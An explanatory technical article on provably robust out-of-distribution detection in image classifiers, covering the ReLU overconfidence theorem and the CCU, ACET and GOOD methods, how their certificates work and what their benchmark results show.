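# Provably robust out-of-distribution detection in Matthias Hein's group at Tübingen

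## Why classifiers are overconfident and what a guarantee would cover

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes by giving each class a probability. The pictures it is trained to sort are called in-distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes, such as a photo of a chimpanzee shown to a classifier for cars, ships and dogs. A simple way to detect such inputs is to distrust the classifier's answer when its highest class probability, called its confidence, is low. This fails when the classifier is confident about unfamiliar pictures, as ordinary neural networks often are. Provably robust OOD detection is the attempt to build classifiers whose confidence on unfamiliar inputs has a mathematically proved upper limit.

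Alexander Meinke, Julian Bitterwolf and Matthias Hein built three such classifiers at the University of Tübingen between 2019 and 2022. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) introduced CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), which uses Gaussian mixtures to lower confidence far from the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which certifies confidence limits around unfamiliar images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) introduced ProoD, which joins a certified detector to an ordinary classifier.

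### Confidence and what it is for

For an input x, a network with K classes first computes one number per class, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σₗ exp(fₗ(x))

The confidence is the largest of the pₖ(x). It cannot fall below 1/K, so for ten classes a confidence of 10% means complete uncertainty.

Low confidence is useful because a larger system can act on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues have in mind medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where the system could respond to low confidence by calling in a human or switching to a safe state. A diagnosis model that is confident about a kind of scan it wasn't trained on would trigger neither response.

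Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that its average confidence was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs was too high, but it still tended to be lower than on familiar ones, so it could be used to detect them. The Tübingen methods also use confidence for detection.

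### The ReLU theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that architecture is a cause of this overconfidence in a large family of networks. They presented the theorem at the CVPR conference in 2019. It covers networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks may contain convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, so the theorem applies to much of standard image classification.

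The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. The input space splits into finitely many convex regions with flat faces, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant, fₖ(x) = ⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ. Since finitely many regions cover an unbounded space, some extend to infinity.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, and the lead of the class with the largest slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩ over every other class grows linearly in α, without limit. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 100%, which is called asymptotic overconfidence.

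A classifier with one input number x and two classes, whose logits are 2x and x, shows the effect. It gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 73% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 10. The probability rises because the input is larger, though it need not resemble the first class any more closely.

The theorem has three conditions:

- **No two classes share the same vector vₖ within a region.** If the two leading classes did, their gap would stop growing: logits of 2x + 1 and 2x give 73% at every x. Hein and colleagues thought this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and a region where it happens only exempts the points in that region.
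- **The result holds for almost every x.** Two different vectors can still have equal slopes in some directions, but a direction drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them.
- **The input space is unbounded.** Images break this condition, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a scaled-up image soon leaves that range.

So the theorem does not by itself show that any valid image gets high confidence. Hein and colleagues tested how much the last condition matters by scaling up images of uniform noise until a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes. They then projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range. On each of their four datasets, at least 98.7% of the projected images still received more than 95% confidence.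 Scaling up inputs as in the proof, then projecting them, is evidently a good way to find valid images that fool a network.

One common adjustment, dividing all logits by a constant (the temperature) before the softmax, does not solve the problem. It shrinks the slopes but keeps their order, so with a temperature of 10 the toy classifier still reaches 99.995% confidence, at x = 100 instead of x = 10. Combining several networks does not solve it either, as *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows for a range of uncertainty measures computed from multiple ReLU classifiers. Less is settled for smooth activations. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the theorem does not automatically extend to them, but reports that a network with the smooth GELU activation diverged in both directions when measured. The MNIST classifier with 91% confidence on noise also used GELU, so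 overconfidence also occurs in networks the theorem does not cover.

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove asymptotic overconfidence. They also proved that some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do not have this problem. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all the training points, these functions are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. They called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

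### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

Preventing asymptotic overconfidence fixes a classifier's confidence in the limit, as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. Valid images all lie in a bounded box, so they never reach that limit. A classifier could have this property and still label the chimpanzee "dog" with 100% confidence.

The other guarantee covers images close to a given OOD image, usually those in the ℓ∞-ball of radius ε, which contains all images obtained by changing each pixel value by at most ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the change is hardly visible. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and an attacker can change each one separately in whichever direction raises the confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a chimpanzee photo and a CIFAR-10 network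 trained to give low confidence on unrelated images. The network's confidence was low on the original photo but high on a version within 0.01 of it.

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the confidence everywhere in such a ball. Each certificate applies to only one image, and a correct bound is of little use if it is as high as 99%. Certificates around any number of test images also don't bound the confidence far away from those images, so neither guarantee implies the other.

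All three methods protect only OOD images. An attacker can still alter a real photo of a dog until the classifier answers "cat", or until its confidence falls so low that the photo is wrongly flagged as OOD. Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. First, an imperceptible change should never turn a chimpanzee into a member of the classifier's classes, so low confidence is clearly correct throughout the ball around an OOD image. The correct behaviour is less clear around a dog photo. Adding something like camera noise leaves it a dog photo, but other small perturbations may make it so untypical that low confidence is arguably correct. Second, making a classifier robust on in-distribution images is known to reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. The second reason seems stronger, because someone worried about altered dog photos will want protection against them even if low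 confidence is arguably correct for some. These methods can provide that protection only in combination with another defence.

### Outlier exposure, ACET and the limits of attacks

The Tübingen methods build on a training scheme without any guarantee. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on two sets of images at once. On the in-distribution images the network learns the correct class as usual. On a large set of unrelated images, the training out-distribution, it learns to give every class the same probability. The loss is

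average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z)

where x is an in-distribution image with class y, z is an unrelated image, and λ sets the weight of the second task. The second term is smallest when every pₖ(z) equals 1/K.

For CIFAR-10 they took the unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and tested on kinds of images not used in training. The chance that a random familiar image got higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. The breadth of the collection seems to matter, because when they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

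Outlier exposure lowers the confidence at the training images themselves and does nothing directly about their surroundings. Hein and colleagues had addressed this in the same paper as the theorem, with adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). For each outlier z, ACET penalises the highest log-confidence in the whole ball:

max over all u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of log Conf(u)

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a normal network, so an attack approximates it at every training step. The attack moves the image 40 times in a direction that raises the confidence and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. The original version of ACET used smoothed noise as outliers, with ε = 0.3. On attacked noise, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 100%, a network trained on the same noise without the attack had 98.5%, and the ACET network had 11.2%. On photos from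 CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, the average was 76.4% with or without ACET. Bitterwolf and colleagues later got much better results from ACET by using the tiny images as outliers.

None of this amounts to a guarantee. An attack returns one altered image, and the confidence on that image is only a lower bound on the maximum in the ball, which may be far higher. This is a particular concern with OOD images because these networks learn to keep their confidence flat around outliers. Where the confidence is flat, its gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow even if there is a high-confidence image elsewhere in the ball. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also started their attacks from images that had worked against other models. Without this step, some of the networks would have looked considerably more robust than they were.

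Meinke and colleagues found that published results had this problem. They re-tested ACET networks and networks from a related method, ATOM, which other researchers had reported as almost perfectly robust at ε = 8/255. The new tests used stronger attacks and a radius of 0.01, about a third of the original. For the CIFAR-100 ACET network, the chance of ranking a familiar image above a CIFAR-10 image fell from 79.8% to 0.2%. For the CIFAR-10 ACET network, tested against CIFAR-100 images, it fell only from 91.2% to 80.5%, a difference in robustness that the original evaluation had not shown.

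### Scoring detection: AUC, AAUC and GAUC

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, it can be high even when confidence on OOD inputs is also high. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, an MNIST classifier separated digits from other handwritten characters with an AUC of 96%, while its average confidence on those characters was 86%. Such a detector is usable only with a high confidence threshold.

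Two variants of the AUC measure the worst case over the ℓ∞-balls. The adversarial AUC (AAUC) replaces the confidence on each OOD image with the highest value that an attack finds in its ball. The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) uses the certified upper bound on the confidence instead. Both leave the in-distribution confidences unchanged.

Suppose two in-distribution images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and there are two OOD images, so that there are four pairs to compare.

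| Confidence used for the OOD images | Values | Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0.3 and 0.5 | 4 of 4 | AUC 100% |
| Highest found by attack | 0.7 and 0.5 | 3 of 4 | AAUC 75% |
| Certificate | 0.95 and 0.65 | 1 of 4 | GAUC 25% |

The true worst-case AUC lies between 25% and 75%. A better attack could lower the upper figure and a tighter proof could raise the lower one, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the attack or the proof is too weak. For outlier exposure and ACET, no useful certificate is available, so the only safe bound on the confidence is 100% and their GAUC is 0. The network may still be fairly robust, because a GAUC of 0 here means only that there is no proof of robustness.

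The usual AUC counts a tied pair as half correct, so a classifier that gives every input the same confidence scores 50% although it distinguishes nothing. Ties could also inflate the GAUC of a certified method. If a network gives exactly 100% confidence to most in-distribution images, and its certified upper bounds on confidence for OOD images are also 100%, the half credit produces a respectable GAUC although nothing has been proved. Limited numerical precision can cause such ties in practice. In an appendix to the GOOD paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a conservative AUC that gives tied pairs no credit, so the constant classifier scores 0. The two versions agree for all the results in the paper.

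## Gaussian mixtures that lower confidence far from the training data

To remove asymptotic overconfidence, Meinke and Hein kept the ReLU network's architecture in CCU and added two density models, one for the images the classifier is meant to sort and one for unrelated images. Where the second density is much larger than the first, the network has almost no influence on the output and every class gets nearly the same probability.

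### The model and its training

Suppose that every input comes either from the in-distribution or from the out-distribution. The probability of class k is then an average over the two cases:

p(k | x) = p(k | x, in) · p(in | x) + p(k | x, out) · p(out | x)

In the first case CCU uses the network's softmax probability, sₖ(x). In the second case the image has nothing to do with the classes, so each class gets 1/K. With w(x) for the probability that x is in-distribution, CCU's output is

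pₖ(x) = w(x) · sₖ(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K

and Bayes' rule gives the weight:

w(x) = p(x | in) / (p(x | in) + λ · p(x | out))

Here λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs. Meinke and Hein set it to 1, although in principle it should depend on how harmful an overconfident prediction would be.

CCU always predicts the same class as the network inside it. It multiplies all K softmax probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same. With ten classes and w = 0.5, for example, a softmax probability of 90% becomes 50% and one of 6% becomes 8%.

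Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped functions with different centres and widths:

p(x | in) = Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−d(x, μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²))

p(x | out) = Σₗ bₗ exp(−d(x, νₗ)² / (2θₗ²))

Each mixture has 100 Gaussians. The widths determine the factors aⱼ and bₗ, because a density must integrate to 1. Gaussian mixtures are a much cruder way to model images than neural density models such as variational autoencoders, but a Gaussian falls off at a known rate. There is no direct way to control what the neural models do far from their training data, and earlier work had found that they can also be overconfident there.

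The distance is d(x, y) = ‖C^(−1/2)(x − y)‖₂, where C is a slightly modified covariance matrix of the training images. It gives more weight to differences in directions in which the training images vary less. If the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.000001, a step of 0.01 has length 0.01 in the first direction and length 10 in the second. This is the largest contrast possible in CCU, because Meinke and Hein raised every eigenvalue of C (the variance along one of its main directions) to at least a millionth of the largest. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be similar, so noise differs from photos mainly in low-variance directions. A noise image can therefore be very far from the training data in this metric even though all its pixel values are valid.

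The network and the two mixtures train together by maximum likelihood. The quantity to maximise is

average of log p_y(x) + λ · average of (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z) + average of log p(x) + λ · average of log p(z)

where x is an in-distribution image with class y, z is an unrelated image from 80 Million Tiny Images, and p( · ) without a class is the overall density, (p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)) / (1 + λ). The first two terms are outlier exposure with CCU's mixed probabilities in place of the softmax. The last two fit the mixtures to the images. After every training step, Meinke and Hein also widened any out-Gaussian that was less than twice as wide as the widest in-Gaussian. The guarantee far from the data depends on the out-Gaussians being wider.

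### Why confidence falls with distance

A wide Gaussian has a lower peak than a narrow one but falls off more slowly, so beyond some distance it is always the larger of the two. Take a single input number x, one in-Gaussian with σ = 1 and one out-Gaussian with θ = 2, both centred at 0, and λ = 1. The ratio of the densities is

p(x | in) / p(x | out) = 2 · exp(−x²/2 + x²/8) = 2 · exp(−3x²/8)

Now suppose that there are ten classes and that the network is fully certain everywhere, which is the worst case.

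| x | In-density divided by out-density | Weight w of the network | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 31% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

The last column holds for any network, including a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 100%.

Theorem 3.1 of Meinke and Hein extends this to many Gaussians in many dimensions. It requires every out-Gaussian to be wider than every in-Gaussian. For an input x, let x* be the nearest training image. Let μ and σ belong to the in-Gaussian whose centre is closest to x relative to its width, and let ν, θ and b belong to the out-Gaussian that contributes most to the out-density at x. With Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, every class probability is at most (1 + η)/K, for a chosen small η, if

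d(x, x*) ≥ d(x*, μ) + d(μ, ν) · (2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ · √( (2/Δ) · log( (K − 1)/(ηλ) · Σⱼ aⱼ / b ) )

As x moves away from all the training images, η can become as small as one likes, so the confidence falls to 1/K.

The formula here differs from the published one. The condition in the paper's appendix has 1/Δ instead of 2/Δ under the last root, and the version in the main text also lacks λ. Both the 2 and the λ follow from the inequality that the proof uses to derive the condition. The one-dimensional case confirms the 2. To keep the confidence to 10.45%, the corrected formula requires a distance of 4, which agrees with the table, while the published one requires only 2.83, where the confidence can still be 18%. The correction changes the distance at which the guarantee begins, but the confidence still falls toward 1/K as the distance grows.

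### Certificates for a whole ball

The same paper's second guarantee, Corollary 3.1, bounds the confidence everywhere in a ball of radius R around an input x₀. Distance is measured by d, so the ball is an ellipsoid in ordinary pixel space.

No point in the ball is closer to an in-centre μⱼ than d(x₀, μⱼ) − R, and none is farther from an out-centre νₗ than d(x₀, νₗ) + R. Putting the first distance into the in-mixture (or zero, if it is negative) and the second into the out-mixture gives an upper limit q(R) on the density ratio throughout the ball. The confidence in the ball is then at most

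(1/K) · (1 + K · q(R)/λ) / (1 + q(R)/λ)

This bound rises with R. If it is below a chosen confidence at R = 0, it reaches that confidence at exactly one radius. Meinke and Hein find this radius by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half that contains the radius.

In the one-dimensional example, the largest ball around x = 4 with a certified confidence of at most 11% has a radius of about 0.17. The confidence stays below 11% up to a distance of 0.28 toward the data. The certified radius is smaller because the bound combines the in-density at the near edge of the ball with the out-density at the far edge, although no point is at both edges.

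### The noise test

Meinke and Hein tested the certificates on 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset. Around each image they computed the largest ball in which they could certify a confidence of at most 1.1/K, which is 11% for CIFAR-10. They then attacked CCU and nine other classifiers inside these balls, with 500 steps and 50 random restarts per image, and measured how well confidence separated the attacked noise from ordinary test images.

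On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0% for outlier exposure, 99.9% for ACET and 100% for CCU. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 2.5%, 95.8% and 100%, in the same order. CCU was almost certain to do well because the test took place in the regions it had certified. The failure of outlier exposure is more informative, because the same CIFAR-10 network had separated unaltered uniform noise from test images with an AUC of 98.8%.

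ACET's good result depended on Meinke and Hein having trained it on altered tiny images. A second version, trained on altered uniform noise with ℓ∞-balls of radius 0.3, reached only 35.9% on CIFAR-10. Although the test also starts from uniform noise, Meinke and Hein point out that its large ellipsoids overlap little with those ℓ∞-balls. Robustness to one kind of change evidently needn't carry over to another, and the same problem later affected CCU's certificates.

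The 100% for CCU comes from an attack, so it is only an upper bound. The certificates alone guarantee 94.7%. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 529 received less than 11% confidence, and these would all rank below the noise if every ball contained a point that reached its bound. In practice, the attack never found a point with confidence above 10.01%, the lowest on any test image. Some of the attacked images looked quite different from the original noise, so the balls may have been too large, but Meinke and Hein checked that none of them contained a training or test image.

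### Where the certificates stop

Uniform noise is an easy case. On unaltered photos from CIFAR-100, CCU trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 94.2%, slightly below the 95.3% of outlier exposure. CCU did better mainly on noise. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, its AUC on smoothed noise was 94.6%, against 86.9% for outlier exposure. Test error on CIFAR-10 was only slightly higher with CCU than with normal training, at 5.8% against 5.6%. On CIFAR-100 it was 25.9% against 23.3%, which is harder to reconcile with the paper's statement that CCU loses no accuracy.

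Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained CCU with their own architecture and tested it on ℓ∞-balls. At ε = 0.01, attacks on CIFAR-100 photos reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUC from 93.0% to 23.3%. For an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, attacks on images of handwritten letters reduced it from 92.9% to 3.1%, below the 31.4% of a normally trained network. The guaranteed AUC was 0 on every dataset, including uniform noise.

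The failure on photos comes from the mixtures. A CCU certificate has to hold even if the network is fully confident, so the certified bound can be low only where the densities alone identify an image as out-of-distribution. Meinke and colleagues concluded that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for this on complex images. A mixture of a hundred Gaussians can distinguish noise from photos, but probably not a chimpanzee from a dog. Low confidence near the chimpanzee image then depends on the network, for which there is no proof. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), a Tübingen dissertation, likewise describes the method's guarantees as limited to very specific perturbations and to data that is very easy to distinguish from the in-distribution.

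On uniform noise the reason is different, because there the AUC under attack was still 100%. The proof fails when one converts CCU's ellipsoids into ℓ∞-balls. An ℓ∞-ball is a cube, and a certificate covers it only if the whole cube fits inside a certified ellipsoid. For n pixel values,

d(x, y) ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ / √c_min ≤ ε · √(n / c_min)

where c_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The ellipsoid therefore needs a radius of R = ε√(n/c_min). (Bitterwolf and colleagues write the factor as √(nλ₁) and call λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of C. Since the distance uses C^(−1/2), λ₁ has to be the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of C, which is 1/c_min.)

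Both parts of this factor are large. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55. The eigenvalues of C also differ enormously, and if the smallest is a millionth of the largest, R is 1,000 times what it would be if every direction had the largest variance. With a radius this large, q(R) combines an in-density close to its peak with an out-density from very far away. Even around uniform noise, the bounds were higher than the confidence on any in-distribution test image.

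Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that the mismatch between the two kinds of ball causes this failure. A tighter conversion might recover some of the guarantee on noise, but not on the photos where the attacks succeeded, because no valid bound can be lower than a confidence that an attack has already found.

### Bayesian ways to fix the limit

Hein also worked on a solution to asymptotic overconfidence that needs no density model. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of the single value per weight that normal training produces, and averages the predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class ReLU classifiers with a Gaussian distribution over the weights.

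Suppose a classifier has one weight v and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−vx)), where v is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. As x grows, this probability approaches 100% if v is positive and 0% if v is negative. Its average over v therefore approaches the probability that v is positive, which is 84%. With a standard deviation of 2, it would approach 69%.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved, using a standard approximation for the average, that the confidence of such networks stays below a limit smaller than 100% however far the input moves. A Gaussian over the weights of the last layer is enough, and it can be added to a trained network without moving the boundary between the two classes. But the limit depends on the covariance of the weights and can be well above 50%, and the proof covers only two classes.

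In their experiments with ten classes, the last-layer method had mixed results on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000. It lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for an MNIST network. A method that covered all layers and needed more computation lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%.

A second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), explains the remaining overconfidence. When one scales an input by α, the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio approaches a constant. The paper adds a random function, a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with α³ instead of α². The ratio then shrinks like 1/√α, and the confidence falls to 1/K for any number of classes, again under approximations.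 The added variance is negligible near the training data, so the average logits and the accuracy do not change.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a similar fix that needs neither Bayesian method. It adds an extra class to an ordinary network. Far from the data, the logit of this class outgrows the others because it is a positively weighted sum of squared features, while they grow only linearly.

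As Meinke and colleagues note, the Bayesian methods come without any robustness guarantees, so they provide no certificates for the ball around an image.

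## Certified confidence limits around unfamiliar images

GOOD calculates an upper bound on confidence from the classifier's weights, without the density models that CCU uses. Bitterwolf and colleagues train the classifier to keep this bound low throughout the ℓ∞-ball around each unrelated image.

### Interval bound propagation

The calculation relies on interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had used IBP to train classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under slight changes to a familiar image.

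IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. In the ball of radius ε around an image x, each pixel value lies between L₀ = x − ε and U₀ = x + ε. For a layer with weights W and biases b, followed by a ReLU, the next limits are

Uᵢ = relu(W⁺Uᵢ₋₁ + W⁻Lᵢ₋₁ + b)

Lᵢ = relu(W⁺Lᵢ₋₁ + W⁻Uᵢ₋₁ + b)

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A unit is largest when its inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights at their lower limits. All the intervals together cost about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, so one can afford to compute them at every training step.

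The confidence depends only on differences between logits. Subtracting the lower limit of one logit from the upper limit of another would give a valid bound, but often a poor one. If two logits are h + 1 and h, with h anywhere between 0 and 5, their difference is always 1, but the separate limits only show that it is at most 6. GOOD therefore builds the subtraction into the last layer, as Gowal and colleagues had done:

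Dₖₗ = (wₖ − wₗ)⁺ · U + (wₖ − wₗ)⁻ · L + bₖ − bₗ

Here wₖ and bₖ are the last-layer weights and bias of class k, and U and L are the limits from the layer before. Dₖₗ is an upper bound on fₖ − fₗ everywhere in the ball. Since pₖ = 1 / Σₗ exp(fₗ − fₖ), the confidence in the ball is at most

max over k of 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ)

With ten classes, the confidence limit is 10% if the bounds on the logit differences between different classes are all 0, 23% if they are all 1, and 94% if they are all 5. For the chimpanzee photo, an attacked version of which fooled outlier exposure, one GOOD network has a confidence limit of 22.7% at ε = 0.01.

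### Why the bounds can be loose

For example, a network with two inputs and two classes might have the hidden units h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁) and the logit difference f₁ − f₂ = h₁ + h₂. Around the point (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, so each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 0.2. IBP adds the hidden units' upper limits to get an upper limit of 0.4 on the logit difference, which corresponds to a confidence of 59.9%.

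But h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger than x₁, so they are never both positive. The true maximum of the difference is therefore 0.2, and the true maximum confidence is 55.0%. IBP's bound is looser because it uses a separate interval for each unit and doesn't account for how the units depend on each other.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose one layer computes the sum and difference of two numbers, and the next recovers the numbers by halving the sum and difference of those results. The numbers are unchanged, but their intervals are twice as wide. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals 1,024 times as wide. GOOD therefore uses fairly shallow networks, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers for CIFAR-10.

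Training can remove much of the looseness. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP bounds are often weak for an arbitrary network, but become fairly tight when the network is trained to minimise them. A ReLU network can achieve this simply by making the upper limit of a unit negative before the ReLU. The unit is then zero throughout the ball, and its interval has no width. If every unit in a layer is zero throughout the ball, the output is constant and the bound is exact. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the outputs of their MNIST networks were constant around most OOD images.

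A constant output is desirable around an OOD image, but around a familiar image the network still needs active units to tell the classes apart. This is probably part of why certified OOD detection reduces accuracy less than certified robustness on familiar images does.

### The training loss

GOOD's loss is the usual classification loss plus κ times a penalty on the certified bound around each unrelated image. The natural penalty would be the logarithm of the confidence bound, but Bitterwolf and colleagues report that it causes numerical problems, especially early in training, when the bounds Dₖₗ are very large. If they are around 50, every exp(−Dₖₗ) is negligible next to the 1 that class k contributes to the sum, so the confidence bound stays at 100% even if training reduces the Dₖₗ to 40.

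They therefore replace every term in the sum with its smallest term, which gives

log confidence ≤ (max over k and l of Dₖₗ) − log K

This bound still responds to changes when the differences are large, and its minimum is still where all logits are equal throughout the ball. But it limits confidence much less tightly. With ten classes and a largest difference of 5, its upper limit on confidence is 1,484%. Bitterwolf and colleagues call it "often quite close" to the bound with the full sum, but that can only be true when the differences are small. They use it only for training and calculate the certificates with the full sum.

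The constant log K has no effect on training, so they drop it. What remains is the largest difference, a, which can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss and would swamp it. The final penalty is therefore

log(a²/2 + 1)

For a = 1,000 this is only about 13. For small a it is close to a²/2, so late in training the penalty still differs between small values of a.

Training can still fail if the penalty starts at full strength. The network then collapses to uniform predictions on all inputs, including familiar ones, and does not recover. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues start from a network that already has low confidence on unrelated images. They raise ε gradually to 0.01 over about 200 passes through the training data and κ over about 300, and train for 900 in total.

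### Training outliers that belong to a class

The penalty makes sense only if the training outliers are unrelated to the classes the network is learning. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that supplies these outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but other pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes remained. If one of these shows a dog, the network can hardly get a low confidence bound around it without becoming less confident about dogs in general.

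Quantile training reduces this conflict. Each training batch contains 128 unrelated images, which the method sorts by their certified penalty. It applies this penalty only to the easiest images, those with the lowest values. For the rest it sets ε to 0, which penalizes high confidence on the image itself but not around it. GOOD₈₀ applies the certified penalty to 80% of the images, GOOD₁₀₀ to all of them, and GOOD₀ is a variant of outlier exposure.

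Pictures of CIFAR-10 classes tend to fall into the harder share, but they still lower the network's confidence on such pictures. The average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 95.1% for a normally trained network, 64.1% for GOOD₈₀ and 53.1% for GOOD₉₅.

Contamination also affects test data, where it lowers a detector's measured performance when the detector is rightly confident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection, Sharpness, and Unlearning* (2026), a Tübingen dissertation, reports that commonly used OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes, contain objects from those classes, which has led to incorrect results. To address this problem, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein introduced NINCO in 2023, a test set checked by hand to contain no such objects.

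### What GOOD certifies

GOOD's best results are on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photos of house numbers. With ε = 0.03, GOOD₁₀₀ had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photos, although it was not trained on any of them. Attacks reduced its AUC to 97.7%, so the true worst case is between 97.3% and 97.7%. The same attacks reduced the AUC of outlier exposure from 100% to 60.2%. Against smoothed noise, GOOD₁₀₀'s guaranteed AUC was only 73.5%, perhaps because house-number images are similarly smooth.

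Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is much more difficult, because both contain small photos of everyday objects and animals. The results at ε = 0.01 were:

| Training method | Accuracy | AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
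| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD₈₀ is provably more robust than outlier exposure here, since its guarantee of 42.3% is far above the 11.0% to which an attack reduced outlier exposure. The guarantee is still weak in absolute terms, and a tighter proof would not help much, because the AAUC of 48.2% means that an attacker can make the network at least as confident on the CIFAR-100 photo as on the CIFAR-10 photo in more than half of all pairs. The average certified bound on confidence for CIFAR-100 photos was 64.4%, which is about the same as the network's average confidence on CIFAR-10 photos and much higher than the chimpanzee's bound of 22.7%.

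GOOD₁₀₀ improves the worst case to between 54.2% and 54.7%, but it separates unaltered photos less well than a normally trained network. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD₈₀ the best compromise.

ACET looks better than both, on unaltered photos and under attack, but its true worst case could be anywhere below 74.5%, and results from attacks can be misleading. Meinke and colleagues later ran a different set of attacks on the published GOOD₈₀ network and got an AAUC of 63.9%, although the earlier attacks had already reduced it to 48.2%. The guaranteed AUC in their test was 42.5%, almost the same as before. ACET's advantage also disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues tripled the radius to ε = 0.03 without retraining. Attacks then reduced ACET to 34.5% and GOOD₈₀ to 36.0%, and GOOD₈₀ still had a guarantee of 32.6%.

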